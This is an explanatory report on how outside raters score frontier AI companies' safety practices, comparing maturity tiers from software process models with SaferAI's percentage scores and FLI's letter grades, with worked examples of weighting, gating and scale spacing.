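# Maturity tiers, percentage scores and letter grades for rating the safety practices of frontier AI companies

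## What an outside rating of an AI company consists of

An outside rating of an AI company is a published judgement of how well the company manages the risks of its models, made by an organisation that the company does not control. This report covers ratings of frontier AI companies (also called labs), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A scorecard is a publication that rates several of these companies using the same method.

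Most scorecards of frontier AI companies give a final percentage or letter grade. Software engineers and security specialists have long used maturity tiers instead, which are a few ordered levels. To reach a level, an organisation must meet all of its requirements and those of every level below it. On the same evidence, two companies can get the same rating in one format and very different ratings in another.

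### Safety frameworks and the need to compare them

Safety frameworks make up much of what raters read. These are policies in which companies set out how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. A typical framework uses if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. The company promises to tighten security or limit release once a model comes close to having it.

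The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies, later joined by four more, pledged to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks. All describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The pledge was voluntary, and some signatories did not keep it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six that had published no framework, including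 Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Legislators have since built on these documents. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires more public disclosure. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write, follow and publish a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other two states with similar frontier AI laws. The Illinois law adds a yearly audit of safety practices by an independent third party, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark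 AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026), which was published while the bill awaited the governor's signature. As of September, Congress had not passed a comprehensive federal law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

A reader cannot tell from any of this which company does better. The California section lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It does not set the thresholds or say how strong the safeguards must be, so two companies can both comply with frameworks of very different strength. Anyone comparing the frameworks has to read more than a hundred pages of policy, in which each company uses its own terms.

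SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, described them as a way to "fill a hole" until governments make such assessments themselves (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, TIME). Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, give further reasons for outside ratings. If one company makes a commitment in public, its rivals find it harder to argue that the commitment is impractical. Investors, regulators and businesses that build on these models can also use a comparison they don't have time to make themselves.

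### The main scorecards

The best-known letter grades come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators (the individual items a scorecard rates), grouped into six domains that each received a grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed.

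SaferAI publishes its ratings as percentages. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 indicators, and the totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who produces AI Lab Watch alone, gives companies percentage scores for what they do to avert catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute dates AI Lab Watch's last update to September 2025.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead measures how much companies disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on society, whether or not the facts disclosed are reassuring. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, which is strong evidence of its openness but little evidence of how it handles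 a dangerous model.

### From evidence to label

FLI describes its rating procedure in four steps and the Stanford team in five, the last of which lets companies clarify their practices. But once a rater has drawn up its indicators, it always makes the same five decisions.

1. **Choose the companies.** SaferAI rated only companies that had published a framework, so Mistral does not appear in its table. The Future of Life Institute starts from the capability of a company's models and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. There Mistral came last, with an F. The missing framework keeps Mistral off one list and helps to put it at the bottom of the other. Independence matters at this step too: SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking.

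2. **Gather evidence.** SaferAI reads frameworks and nothing else. FLI adds technical documentation, benchmark results, press reports and a survey of the companies. Stanford asks companies for transparency reports and compiles the information itself where they send none. Each rating also has a cut-off date, and companies revise their policies quickly. Anthropic's 34% belongs to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025; METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions.

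3. **Rate the indicators.** A rater compares the evidence with a description of good practice and assigns a value. SaferAI does this for every indicator. FLI's reviewers read the evidence indicator by indicator but grade only whole domains.

4. **Weight and combine.** A weight is the share of the total that an indicator or domain contributes. SaferAI publishes its weights, while FLI lets each reviewer decide what matters most within a domain. Stein-Perlman weights items both by their importance for safety and by how much they reveal about a company, and is frank about the result: the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls", as Stein-Perlman (2025) puts it on the site.

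5. **Publish a label.** Anthropic has come first under three different labels. SaferAI's 2024 edition gave it 2.2 out of 5 and the word "moderate". The later edition gave it 34%, and FLI gave it a C+. Most readers would probably take 34% for a failed exam and "moderate" for a pass. The figure of 2.2 out of 5 equals 44%, but the drop to 34% does not measure a decline, because SaferAI had meanwhile narrowed its evidence from all public documents to frameworks alone.

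### What the numbers can bear

The fourth step depends on an unstated assumption about measurement. On an ordinal scale, values have only an order. SaferAI's raters, for instance, treat a practice that a framework has "moderately addressed" as better than one it has "partially addressed", but these labels don't specify how much better. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing being measured, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30.

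A rater can replace the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others that keep the same order, and no information is lost. An interval scale permits only replacements of the form *y* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Converting an interval scale this way never changes which company has the higher mean, but renumbering an ordinal scale can.

The numbers assigned to a scale's levels can change which of two companies ranks higher, even if their practices stay the same. SaferAI allows seven scores for each indicator: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100. If one company scores 0, 50 and 90 on three equally weighted indicators and another scores 10, 25 and 100, the first ranks higher, with a mean of 46.7 against 45. If the same seven levels were numbered 0 to 6, the first company would score 0, 3 and 5, a mean of 2.7. The second would score 1, 2 and 6,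 a mean of 3, and would rank higher.

Anyone who averages ordinal ratings assumes that a ten-point gain improves safety by the same amount anywhere on the scale. That may be roughly right, but it needs an argument. Stelling and colleagues spaced their scale unevenly, with finer gradations at the extremes, because telling absence from minimal presence takes more precision than telling two middling efforts apart. This explains why raters need the finer gradations, but it doesn't show that a move from 25 to 50 reduces risk two and a half times as much as a move from 0 to 10, as averaging the scores implies.

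Readers questioned the percentage scores in comments on Stein-Perlman (2025), *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the current AI Lab Watch scorecard. One asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and another asked why the site displayed so many numbers when its author had doubts about them. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that a more cautious design would lose. One of the site's designers added that they help readers see where to look in what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. That is a fair defence of numbers as an index to the evidence, but it does not answer the first reader's question about what the total measures.

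How much the assumption matters depends on the comparison. If one company does at least as well as another on every indicator, its overall score will be at least as high however the scale is spaced. Anthropic comes close to meeting this condition against OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more, with only two exceptions among 100 indicators. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic leads Cohere in all four domains, by 16 to 42 points, and only a very odd spacing would reverse that. By contrast, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, with Meta ahead in three domains and Google DeepMind in the fourth. The spacing of the scale could easily produce a one-point gap like this.

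Even with a perfect interval scale, a rater would still have to decide whether strength in one practice should make up for weakness in another. For example, two invented companies might be rated on four practices of equal weight.

| | Practice 1 | Practice 2 | Practice 3 | Practice 4 | Average | Tier requiring at least 50 on every practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | Not admitted |
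| Company B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Admitted |

The companies have the same average because averaging allows compensation, meaning that company A's three strong results offset its weak one. The tier includes a gate, a requirement that a company must meet regardless of its other results, and company A fails it.

Which verdict is better depends on what the practices do. If the fourth practice is protecting model weights against theft, the tier is better, because company A's excellent controls on its own service are of little use once someone has stolen the model and runs it elsewhere. If the four practices each reduce a separate risk by a similar amount, the average is more accurate, and the tier is unfair to a company that does three things very well. The tier has the technical advantage of needing only an ordinal scale, since a rater only has to know whether each practice reaches the required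 level. Its drawback is that it treats a company that narrowly misses one requirement the same as a company that misses all four by a wide margin.

### Levels that companies assign to their own models

Frontier AI companies also publish their own levels, which are easy to confuse with ratings. The best known are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, one threshold for stricter safeguards is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold is the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and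 a model at Critical needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Such a level describes a model or the protections around it, and the company itself decides when a model has reached it. OpenAI classes a model as High if the model could add significantly to an existing risk of severe harm, so a high level is not a sign of good safety practices. A company with a weak model and no safety staff could truthfully report that it had crossed no threshold, and an outside rater would still give it a poor grade. The EU Code of Practice adds to the confusion by requiring signatories to define "systemic risk tiers", which sort models by what they can do rather than organisations by how well they work, as maturity tiers do.

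SaferAI gives credit to a safety framework that defines its thresholds clearly, but Stelling and colleagues concede that a company could earn this credit with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A company can also remove its thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

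## How maturity tiers are assigned

The best-known maturity tiers come from the Capability Maturity Model for software (CMM), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute began to develop in 1986. The institute's sponsor, the US Department of Defense, needed to know which contractors could deliver the software it was paying for.

### From a questionnaire to five levels

In *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (1993), Paulk, Curtis and colleagues trace the maturity framework to Philip Crosby's book *Quality Is Free*, which describes five stages in which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and others at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the stages to software. Humphrey took the framework to the Software Engineering Institute in 1986 and added the maturity levels.

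*A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) set out the first rating method a year later, at the request of the US Air Force. A trained team visited each bidder, normally for at least three working days. It asked yes-or-no questions about several of the bidder's projects and requested documents to back up the answers. A project reached level 2 if at least 80% of the answers to the level 2 questions were yes, including at least 90% of the answers to those marked with an asterisk. For level 3, the team pooled the questions for levels 2 and 3 and applied the same two thresholds, and so on up to level 5. It then averaged the projects' levels to rate the whole organisation. According to a footnote, the thresholds were "arbitrarily established" to make the ratings more consistent and objective.

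This first version let strong results at a lower level offset much weaker results at a higher one. Suppose levels 2 and 3 had 40 questions each. A project with 40 yeses at level 2 and 24 at level 3 would have 64 out of 80, or exactly 80%. If it also passed the asterisked questions, it would reach level 3 despite answering yes to only 60% of the level 3 questions.

The 1993 version is stricter. It replaces the thresholds with 18 "key process areas", each with a set of goals. To reach a level, an organisation must achieve every goal in every area at that level and below.

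| Level | How the organisation works | Key process areas added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | It improvises, and success depends on individuals. | None |
| 2. Repeatable | It plans and tracks each project, so it can repeat earlier successes. | Six, including project planning, quality assurance and the management of subcontractors |
| 3. Defined | It has one documented standard process, which each project adapts. | Seven, including a training programme and peer reviews |
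| 4. Managed | It measures its process and products and keeps the results within set limits. | Two: quantitative process management and software quality management |
| 5. Optimizing | It uses the measurements to keep improving the process. | Three: defect prevention, technology change management and process change management |

### The rule for a level

Let *R*ⱼ be the set of requirements that a model attaches to level *j*. An organisation's level is then:

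*L* = max { *k* : the organisation meets every requirement in *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₖ }

In the CMM, *R*₁ is empty, so every organisation is at least at level 1. In practice, an assessor finds the lowest level at which the organisation misses a requirement and assigns the level below it.

Suppose a contractor achieves every goal from level 2 to level 5 except one level 2 goal on managing subcontractors. It is rated level 1, the same as contractors with no settled processes. Improving at the higher levels can't raise its rating, but fixing that one gap would move it directly to level 5.

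The formula has no weights, so the designers of a maturity model decide which requirements matter most by assigning each one to a level. An organisation that misses a level 2 goal stays at level 1, while one that misses only a level 5 goal can still reach level 4. Moving a requirement to a different level can therefore change a rating as much as changing a weight can change an average.

### Levels for organisations and levels for processes

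The CMM is a staged model, which gives one level to a whole organisation. A continuous model rates each process separately, producing a profile. It might put a company at level 4 for protecting its model weights, level 3 for responding to incidents and level 1 for forecasting what its next model will be able to do. A staged model would give the same company a single level, which the weak forecasting might determine.

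The CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), came in staged and continuous forms and covered systems engineering as well as software. The staged form appeared as the Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001). CMMI also renamed some levels, so "managed" means level 4 in the CMM but level 2 in CMMI. The same label can't be compared across models without checking the definitions.

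The institute did not want buyers to rely on the maturity level alone when choosing between companies. According to *A Mature View of the CMM* by Curtis, one of the model's main contributors, the institute trained the people who evaluated contractors to compare the risk of hiring each bidder by looking at its profile of strengths and weaknesses, instead of scoring maturity levels.

### The percentages inside a tier

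ISO/IEC 33020, an international standard for rating processes, shows how much numerical judgement a tier can contain. It defines six levels for each process, from 0 (incomplete) to 5 (innovating) (ISO/IEC, 2019). Each level above 0 has one or more attributes, which are properties that an assessor can rate. Level 1 has one attribute, which is whether the process achieves its purpose. Level 2 has two attributes, covering how the organisation manages the work and how it controls the resulting documents. Level 3 has three, covering whether a standard process exists, whether people use it, and whether anyone checks and improves it.

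The assessor gives each attribute one of four ratings. VDA Quality Management Center's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026), a version of the scheme for suppliers of car electronics, reproduces the percentage bands behind them:

- **Not achieved:** 0 to 15%.
- **Partially achieved:** more than 15% and up to 50%.
- **Largely achieved:** more than 50% and up to 85%.
- **Fully achieved:** more than 85%.

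To reach a level, a process must be rated at least "largely achieved" on every attribute of that level and "fully achieved" on every attribute of the levels below. The car industry's version uses the same rule but leaves out the third attribute of level 3. It also covers the training and testing of machine learning models, so assessors can already give that work a capability level, although the scheme was not written for frontier AI companies.

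Suppose an assessor uses all six ISO attributes up to level 3 to rate how two invented companies test new models for dangerous capabilities.

| Attribute | Level | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process achieves its purpose | 1 | 92%, fully | 86%, fully |
| Management of the work | 2 | 88%, fully | 51%, largely |
| Control of documents | 2 | 84%, largely | 51%, largely |
| Standard process exists | 3 | 95%, fully | 10%, not |
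| Standard process in use | 3 | 90%, fully | 10%, not |
| Checks and improvement | 3 | 90%, fully | 10%, not |
| **Average** | | **89.8%** | **36.3%** |
| **Capability level** | | **2** | **2** |

Both processes are at level 2, although one's average is more than 50 points higher. Company C misses level 3 because its control of documents, at 84%, is only "largely achieved". A score of 86% would raise the process to level 3. If company D's score for managing the work fell from 51% to 50%, its process would drop to level 1.

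Tiers have an advantage over averages because the level rule needs only the order of the four ratings, but somebody still has to decide where "largely" ends and "fully" begins. The standard puts that boundary at 85%, although an assessor who reads documents and interviews staff can hardly tell 84% from 86%. If the boundary were 80%, company C would be at level 3 without changing anything it does.

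The standard allows an assessor to combine ratings from several projects, or from several outcomes of one process, into a single rating for an attribute. If the assessor averages them, a high rating for one project can offset a low rating for another before the level rule applies.

### A maturity framework for safety commitments

The most detailed proposal for applying maturity levels to AI safety frameworks comes from *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which discusses how an independent reviewer could establish whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks.

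Many commitments are too vague to check directly. A company might promise to seek outside feedback on a report about a model's capabilities, for example, without stating how much feedback or from whom. A reviewer can grade such promises as they stand, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company can also turn them into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer marks as present or absent, such as a threat review every quarter. The remaining option is a process maturity framework, which works as follows:

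1. The company, or a firm it hires, lists the processes it needs in order to carry out its commitments.
2. It describes what each process looks like at each of five levels. It can write these descriptions from scratch or adapt an existing model such as CMMI.
3. It sets a target level for each process. This is often the third level, since not every process needs to be at the top.
4. The reviewer examines the evidence, works out the current level of each process and compares it with the target. If the process reaches its target, the company is complying with the commitments that depend on it.

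This is a continuous model with a pass mark for each process. Homewood and colleagues illustrate it with a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds. They take the general maturity levels from the Institute of Internal Auditors and add requirements for forecasting.

| Level | What the company does about forecasting |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | It makes few forecasts or none. |
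| 2. Repeatable | It describes its forecasting process, repeats it on a cycle (every quarter, for instance) and makes some use of the results in management decisions. |
| 3. Defined and managed | It describes the process fully and follows it consistently. Forecasts allow for emergent capabilities, and managers use them fully in deciding how to prepare. |
| 4. Sustained | It regularly takes in outside feedback, has measures for tracking the accuracy of its forecasts and updates them when new information arrives. |
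| 5. Optimized | Its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can reproduce the accuracy figures. |

A reviewer at level 5 might recalculate the company's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that then occurred would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

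Only level 5 requires the forecasts to be accurate. At level 3, the usual target, a company could make poor forecasts on schedule, show them to its managers every time and still pass. That is acceptable in a compliance review, because the company promised to forecast and did, but it would be a weak basis for a safety rating. The company also writes the framework, and may write the levels and targets too, so it can make passing easier by promising less.

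Homewood and colleagues expect that staff would find defined processes easier to follow than vague promises, that reviewers could point to the part of a process that needs work, and that the company would have a reason to keep improving between reviews. They concede that the framework would probably be expensive to create and use, and that the burden would continue wherever compliance depends on continual improvement. The framework might also draw attention away from problems that need only a single fix. They note that reviewers do not commonly use maturity frameworks to check compliance. They also suggest a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive form of review, none of which uses maturity levels. The minimal form grades the commitments as written, and the other two use controls.

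### Whether practices mature in a fixed order

In a staged model, an organisation that fails level 2 gets no credit for a level 4 practice. This is reasonable if the level 4 practice doesn't work without the lower-level ones, but otherwise the rating leaves out useful information.

Paulk and colleagues argue that each level depends on the one below. An organisation that can't plan its projects usually won't keep to a standard engineering process, because managers drop it when they run short of time or money. If projects don't share a standard process, measurements from one are of little use for another. And until the organisation has brought its results within narrow limits, random variation will hide the effect of any improvement it tries.

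The same authors allow many exceptions to the order of the levels. An organisation at level 1 may benefit from peer reviews, which belong to level 3, or from trying out new technologies, which belongs to level 5. They often advise organisations at level 1 to set up a group responsible for the software process, although this is a feature of level 3. They had also seen very few organisations at levels 4 and 5 and defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries, so the upper part of the order was closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

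In *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994), James Bach, a software process specialist who had worked at Borland, argued that most and perhaps all of the CMM's key practices could be useful at level 1, depending on the organisation. Borland's teams reviewed finished projects to learn from them, which looked to Bach like defect prevention, a level 5 practice. He also thought training, a level 3 requirement, was especially important at level 1. In his view, the CMM sorts practices into layers without explaining how they affect one another.

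Curtis replied that the CMM doesn't forbid adopting practices early, but that they may not last. Peer reviews are very effective, but they are among the first things a project drops when its schedule is absurdly short. Experienced consultants therefore introduce them as soon as an organisation can protect them, without worrying much about whether it has reached level 3.

This supports the CMM as advice but makes it harder to defend as a rating. If an organisation at level 1 can run effective peer reviews and keep them going under pressure, its level understates what it does. Bach (1997) later introduced an article by Judy Bamberger, who had helped draft the CMM but wrote of ignoring maturity levels and ratings.

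The order is easier to believe within a single process than across an organisation. A company can hardly follow a forecasting process consistently before it has decided what the process is, and it can't track the accuracy of forecasts it doesn't make. The proposal by Homewood and colleagues only assumes an order within a single process. A staged rating of AI companies would have to assume one across the whole organisation, and it is hard to see why that would hold, since a company could protect its model weights very well while making no forecasts at all.

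### Whether mature processes give better results

Buyers cared about maturity because they expected it to predict results. Paulk and colleagues expected that as an organisation moved up, its projects would come closer to their targets on average, results would vary less from project to project, and the targets themselves would shift to lower costs and shorter schedules.

Bach found the evidence for this vague. Most of it came from large government contractors and from Humphrey's experience with mainframe computers. The success stories could equally well show that people do better when they work together on almost anything, and data on failures was curiously lacking. Only a controlled comparison with other ways of improving software could settle the question. Microsoft, Borland and other successful companies would probably have rated level 1. IBM reportedly scored high on maturity but still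 badly mishandled a major air traffic control project.

Curtis replied that IBM officials had admitted the trouble came from bypassing many of their standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. That supports the claim that good processes help, but it also shows a limit of the rating, because the customer could not tell from a high level that the company would abandon its processes under pressure. In its own standard, ISO/IEC similarly warns that a capability level means an organisation can perform a process at that level, with no guarantee that it will.

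Better evidence came six years after Bach's article. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 software products from one large IT company. It compared process maturity, as assessed with the CMM, with each product's quality, development effort and cycle time (how long it took to develop). Higher maturity was associated with more development effort, as critics of heavy processes would expect. It was also associated with higher quality, which saved time and effort because there were fewer defects to correct. These savings were larger than the added work, so the net effect of greater maturity was a shorter cycle and less effort overall.

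This result counts against the view that maturity is only paperwork. Studying one company also removes many differences between employers from the comparison. But 30 products from a single company are limited evidence. The study also found only associations, and a company that improves its processes may be hiring better engineers or buying better tools at the same time. It did not compare the CMM with a rival method, which was the test Bach had asked for. In a 1999 postscript, Bach repeated that studies favouring the model ignored the alternatives, but he accepted that it was useful as a list of issues to consider.

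Other research supports this link, with similar limits. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, an earlier conference paper by the same team (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan), also linked process improvement to higher quality, shorter cycles and less effort, including effort on supporting work such as quality assurance. Agrawal and Chari analysed 37 level 5 projects from four organisations. They found that most of the factors previously thought to drive effort, quality and cycle time mattered less in these projects, which fits the prediction that mature organisations get steadier results. However, the sample included no projects at lower levels for comparison.

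Applying these findings to frontier AI companies is a large step. Software defects are common enough that researchers can measure whether they become rarer. The harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a company with poor processes may go years without one. AI technology is also changing fast. Paulk and colleagues warn that new technologies make results more variable and lower what even a mature process can deliver, although they expect mature organisations to notice problems sooner. Given the software research, it is reasonable to expect that a well-run process for testing models will miss less than an improvised one, but the research doesn't estimate how much safer a company at level 3 is than one at level 2.

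### Staged tiers for AI

None of the main scorecards of frontier AI companies uses staged tiers, and no other published outside rating appears to. SaferAI's 2024 scale ran from 0 to 5 and resembled a set of levels, but it produced fractional scores such as 2.2. The proposed AI Assurance Levels grade how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company, not how well the company manages risk.

Strict tiers would also fail to separate the companies at present. SaferAI's highest total for a safety framework in 2025 was 34%. The total is a weighted average of domain scores, so all twelve companies must have scored 34% or less in at least one domain. If the first tier above the bottom required more than 50% in every domain, which is where "largely achieved" begins in the ISO standard, no company would reach it. Anthropic, at 34%, would have the same label as Cohere, at 8%. The labels might also stay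 the same for a long time. Paulk and colleagues estimated that moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years and each later step about two years, but companies revise their safety frameworks much faster than that.

The nearest working example, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), rates AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. It gives each release of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. Language models score the release from 0 to 3 on each of 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent's runs have a limit and whether it protects secrets. A weighted score earns one stripe for every 12.5 points, but gates limit how many stripes an agent can keep. To get more than two, it must have shown its safety behaviours in actual runs, however good its code and documentation look.

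Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The gates and other thresholds decided these levels, not the weights in the score. The team revised its rules after seeing the first results and has not yet validated the levels, so the trial is evidence about how such a scheme behaves, not about the quality of the agents.

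The other twelve agents got no definite level because the language models had not seen the files they needed. An outside rater of AI companies would often have the same problem. To assign a level, a rater must answer yes or no for every requirement, and public documents may not support either answer. The rater can still find the lowest possible level by counting every unknown requirement as missed, and the highest by counting every one as met. Naik and colleagues report such a range when they can't determine a level. For a company that publishes very little, the range could cover every tier.

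## How percentage scores are calculated

Percentage scores handle missing evidence better than tiers do, because a company can earn partial credit for an indicator and gets 0% on any subject it publishes nothing about. SaferAI's ratings are a good example to work through because SaferAI has published the checklists, weights and reasoning behind them.

### What the indicators ask for

SaferAI took its 65 indicators from an earlier proposal by its founder and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four domains:

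- **Risk identification:** how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- **Risk treatment:** how it secures its models, prevents misuse, guards against loss of control and keeps monitoring after release.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public.

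SaferAI calls this standard aspirational. A score of 100% represents what people might expect of an industry with decades of experience handling dangerous technology, and SaferAI says that low scores may be natural for a young field. A total of 34% therefore means that a framework earned about a third of the available credit, not that the company has dealt with a third of the risk.

### From wording to a score

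Each indicator has a checklist of things the framework should contain. The rater compares the framework with the checklist and chooses one of seven scores.

| Score | What the rater finds in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A minimal reference, with almost no detail on how the company would carry it out |
| 25% | Limited information and some sign that the company has started planning |
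| 50% | A structured approach with decent information but important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail that takes account of edge cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard on every aspect |

SaferAI's full definitions also refer to how complete the "implementation" appears, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) therefore explained a score of 100% as exemplary implementation. The raters see only what a company has written in its framework, so "implementation" is easy to misread as a measure of what the company does.

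One indicator in the second domain covers risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. The checklist calls for a clear and explicit tolerance for each type of risk. A company can state it as a number, such as deaths from a biological weapon or economic damage from a cyberattack, or describe a scenario that it would not accept. Three frameworks show how the wording turns into a score:

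- **Meta, 75%.** It describes catastrophic outcomes that it must try to prevent for each type of risk. One is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams carried out at scale.
- **xAI, 50%.** It gives figures for misuse: more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. It sets no tolerance for losing control of a model.
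- **Google DeepMind, 10%.** It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It also declines to set a tolerance for misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

xAI was more precise than Meta but scored lower, because this indicator rewards covering every risk and accepts a description in words. A separate indicator rewards precision. It asks for a tolerance that combines severity with probability, such as no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people (an expected 0.1 deaths per year). No company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

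Scores near the top of the scale usually go to specific promises. Anthropic got 100% for stating how often it would test its models, because it set both a time interval and an amount of additional computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver, a South Korean company, got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Amazon scored 74% across several indicators on protecting models from theft, after providing nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI got 0% for writing that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

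### "May" and "will"

SaferAI scores firm commitments higher than optional ones, so a company gets more credit for writing "we will" than "we may consider". It reasons that one purpose of a framework is to settle practices before a risk appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine them in advance. If a company says only that it may consider an action, nobody can later show that it broke a commitment.

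OpenAI and G42 were the only companies to describe a process for outside checks on their safeguards against misuse, but both left themselves free to skip it, and each scored 25%. SaferAI also gives optional wording as one reason Google DeepMind finished just behind Meta. DeepMind's framework lists safeguards that it "may include" once a model crosses a threshold for misuse.

SaferAI doesn't apply a fixed deduction for the word "may". Another indicator measures whether a company would halt development if it could not make a model safe enough. Meta clearly commits to stopping, while xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Both scored 50%, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta lost credit because its promise applies only if a model "uniquely" makes a catastrophe possible, and OpenAI because it did not address withdrawing a model already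 in use. These objections are reasonable, but it is hard to see why they should lower the score as much as xAI's hedging does. Because the score combines different faults, a reader who cares about a particular promise has to go back to the text.

For some indicators, a company can reach the same goal in more than one way, and SaferAI takes the highest score among the alternatives. Suppose a company's framework describes poor in-house testing, which scores 10%, and excellent outside testing, which scores 90%. The company gets 90% rather than the average of 50%. This makes sense if the outside tests can replace the in-house ones, but it gives the company too much credit if each kind of test finds problems that the other misses.

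### From indicator scores to a total

SaferAI gives each indicator a weight according to how important it judges the practice to be. If a domain has *n* indicators with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to 1, its score is:

*D* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

The four domains count equally, so the total is:

*T* = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄) / 4

For Anthropic, this gives (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which SaferAI publishes as 34%. The same calculation reproduces the other eleven totals.

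| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
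| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
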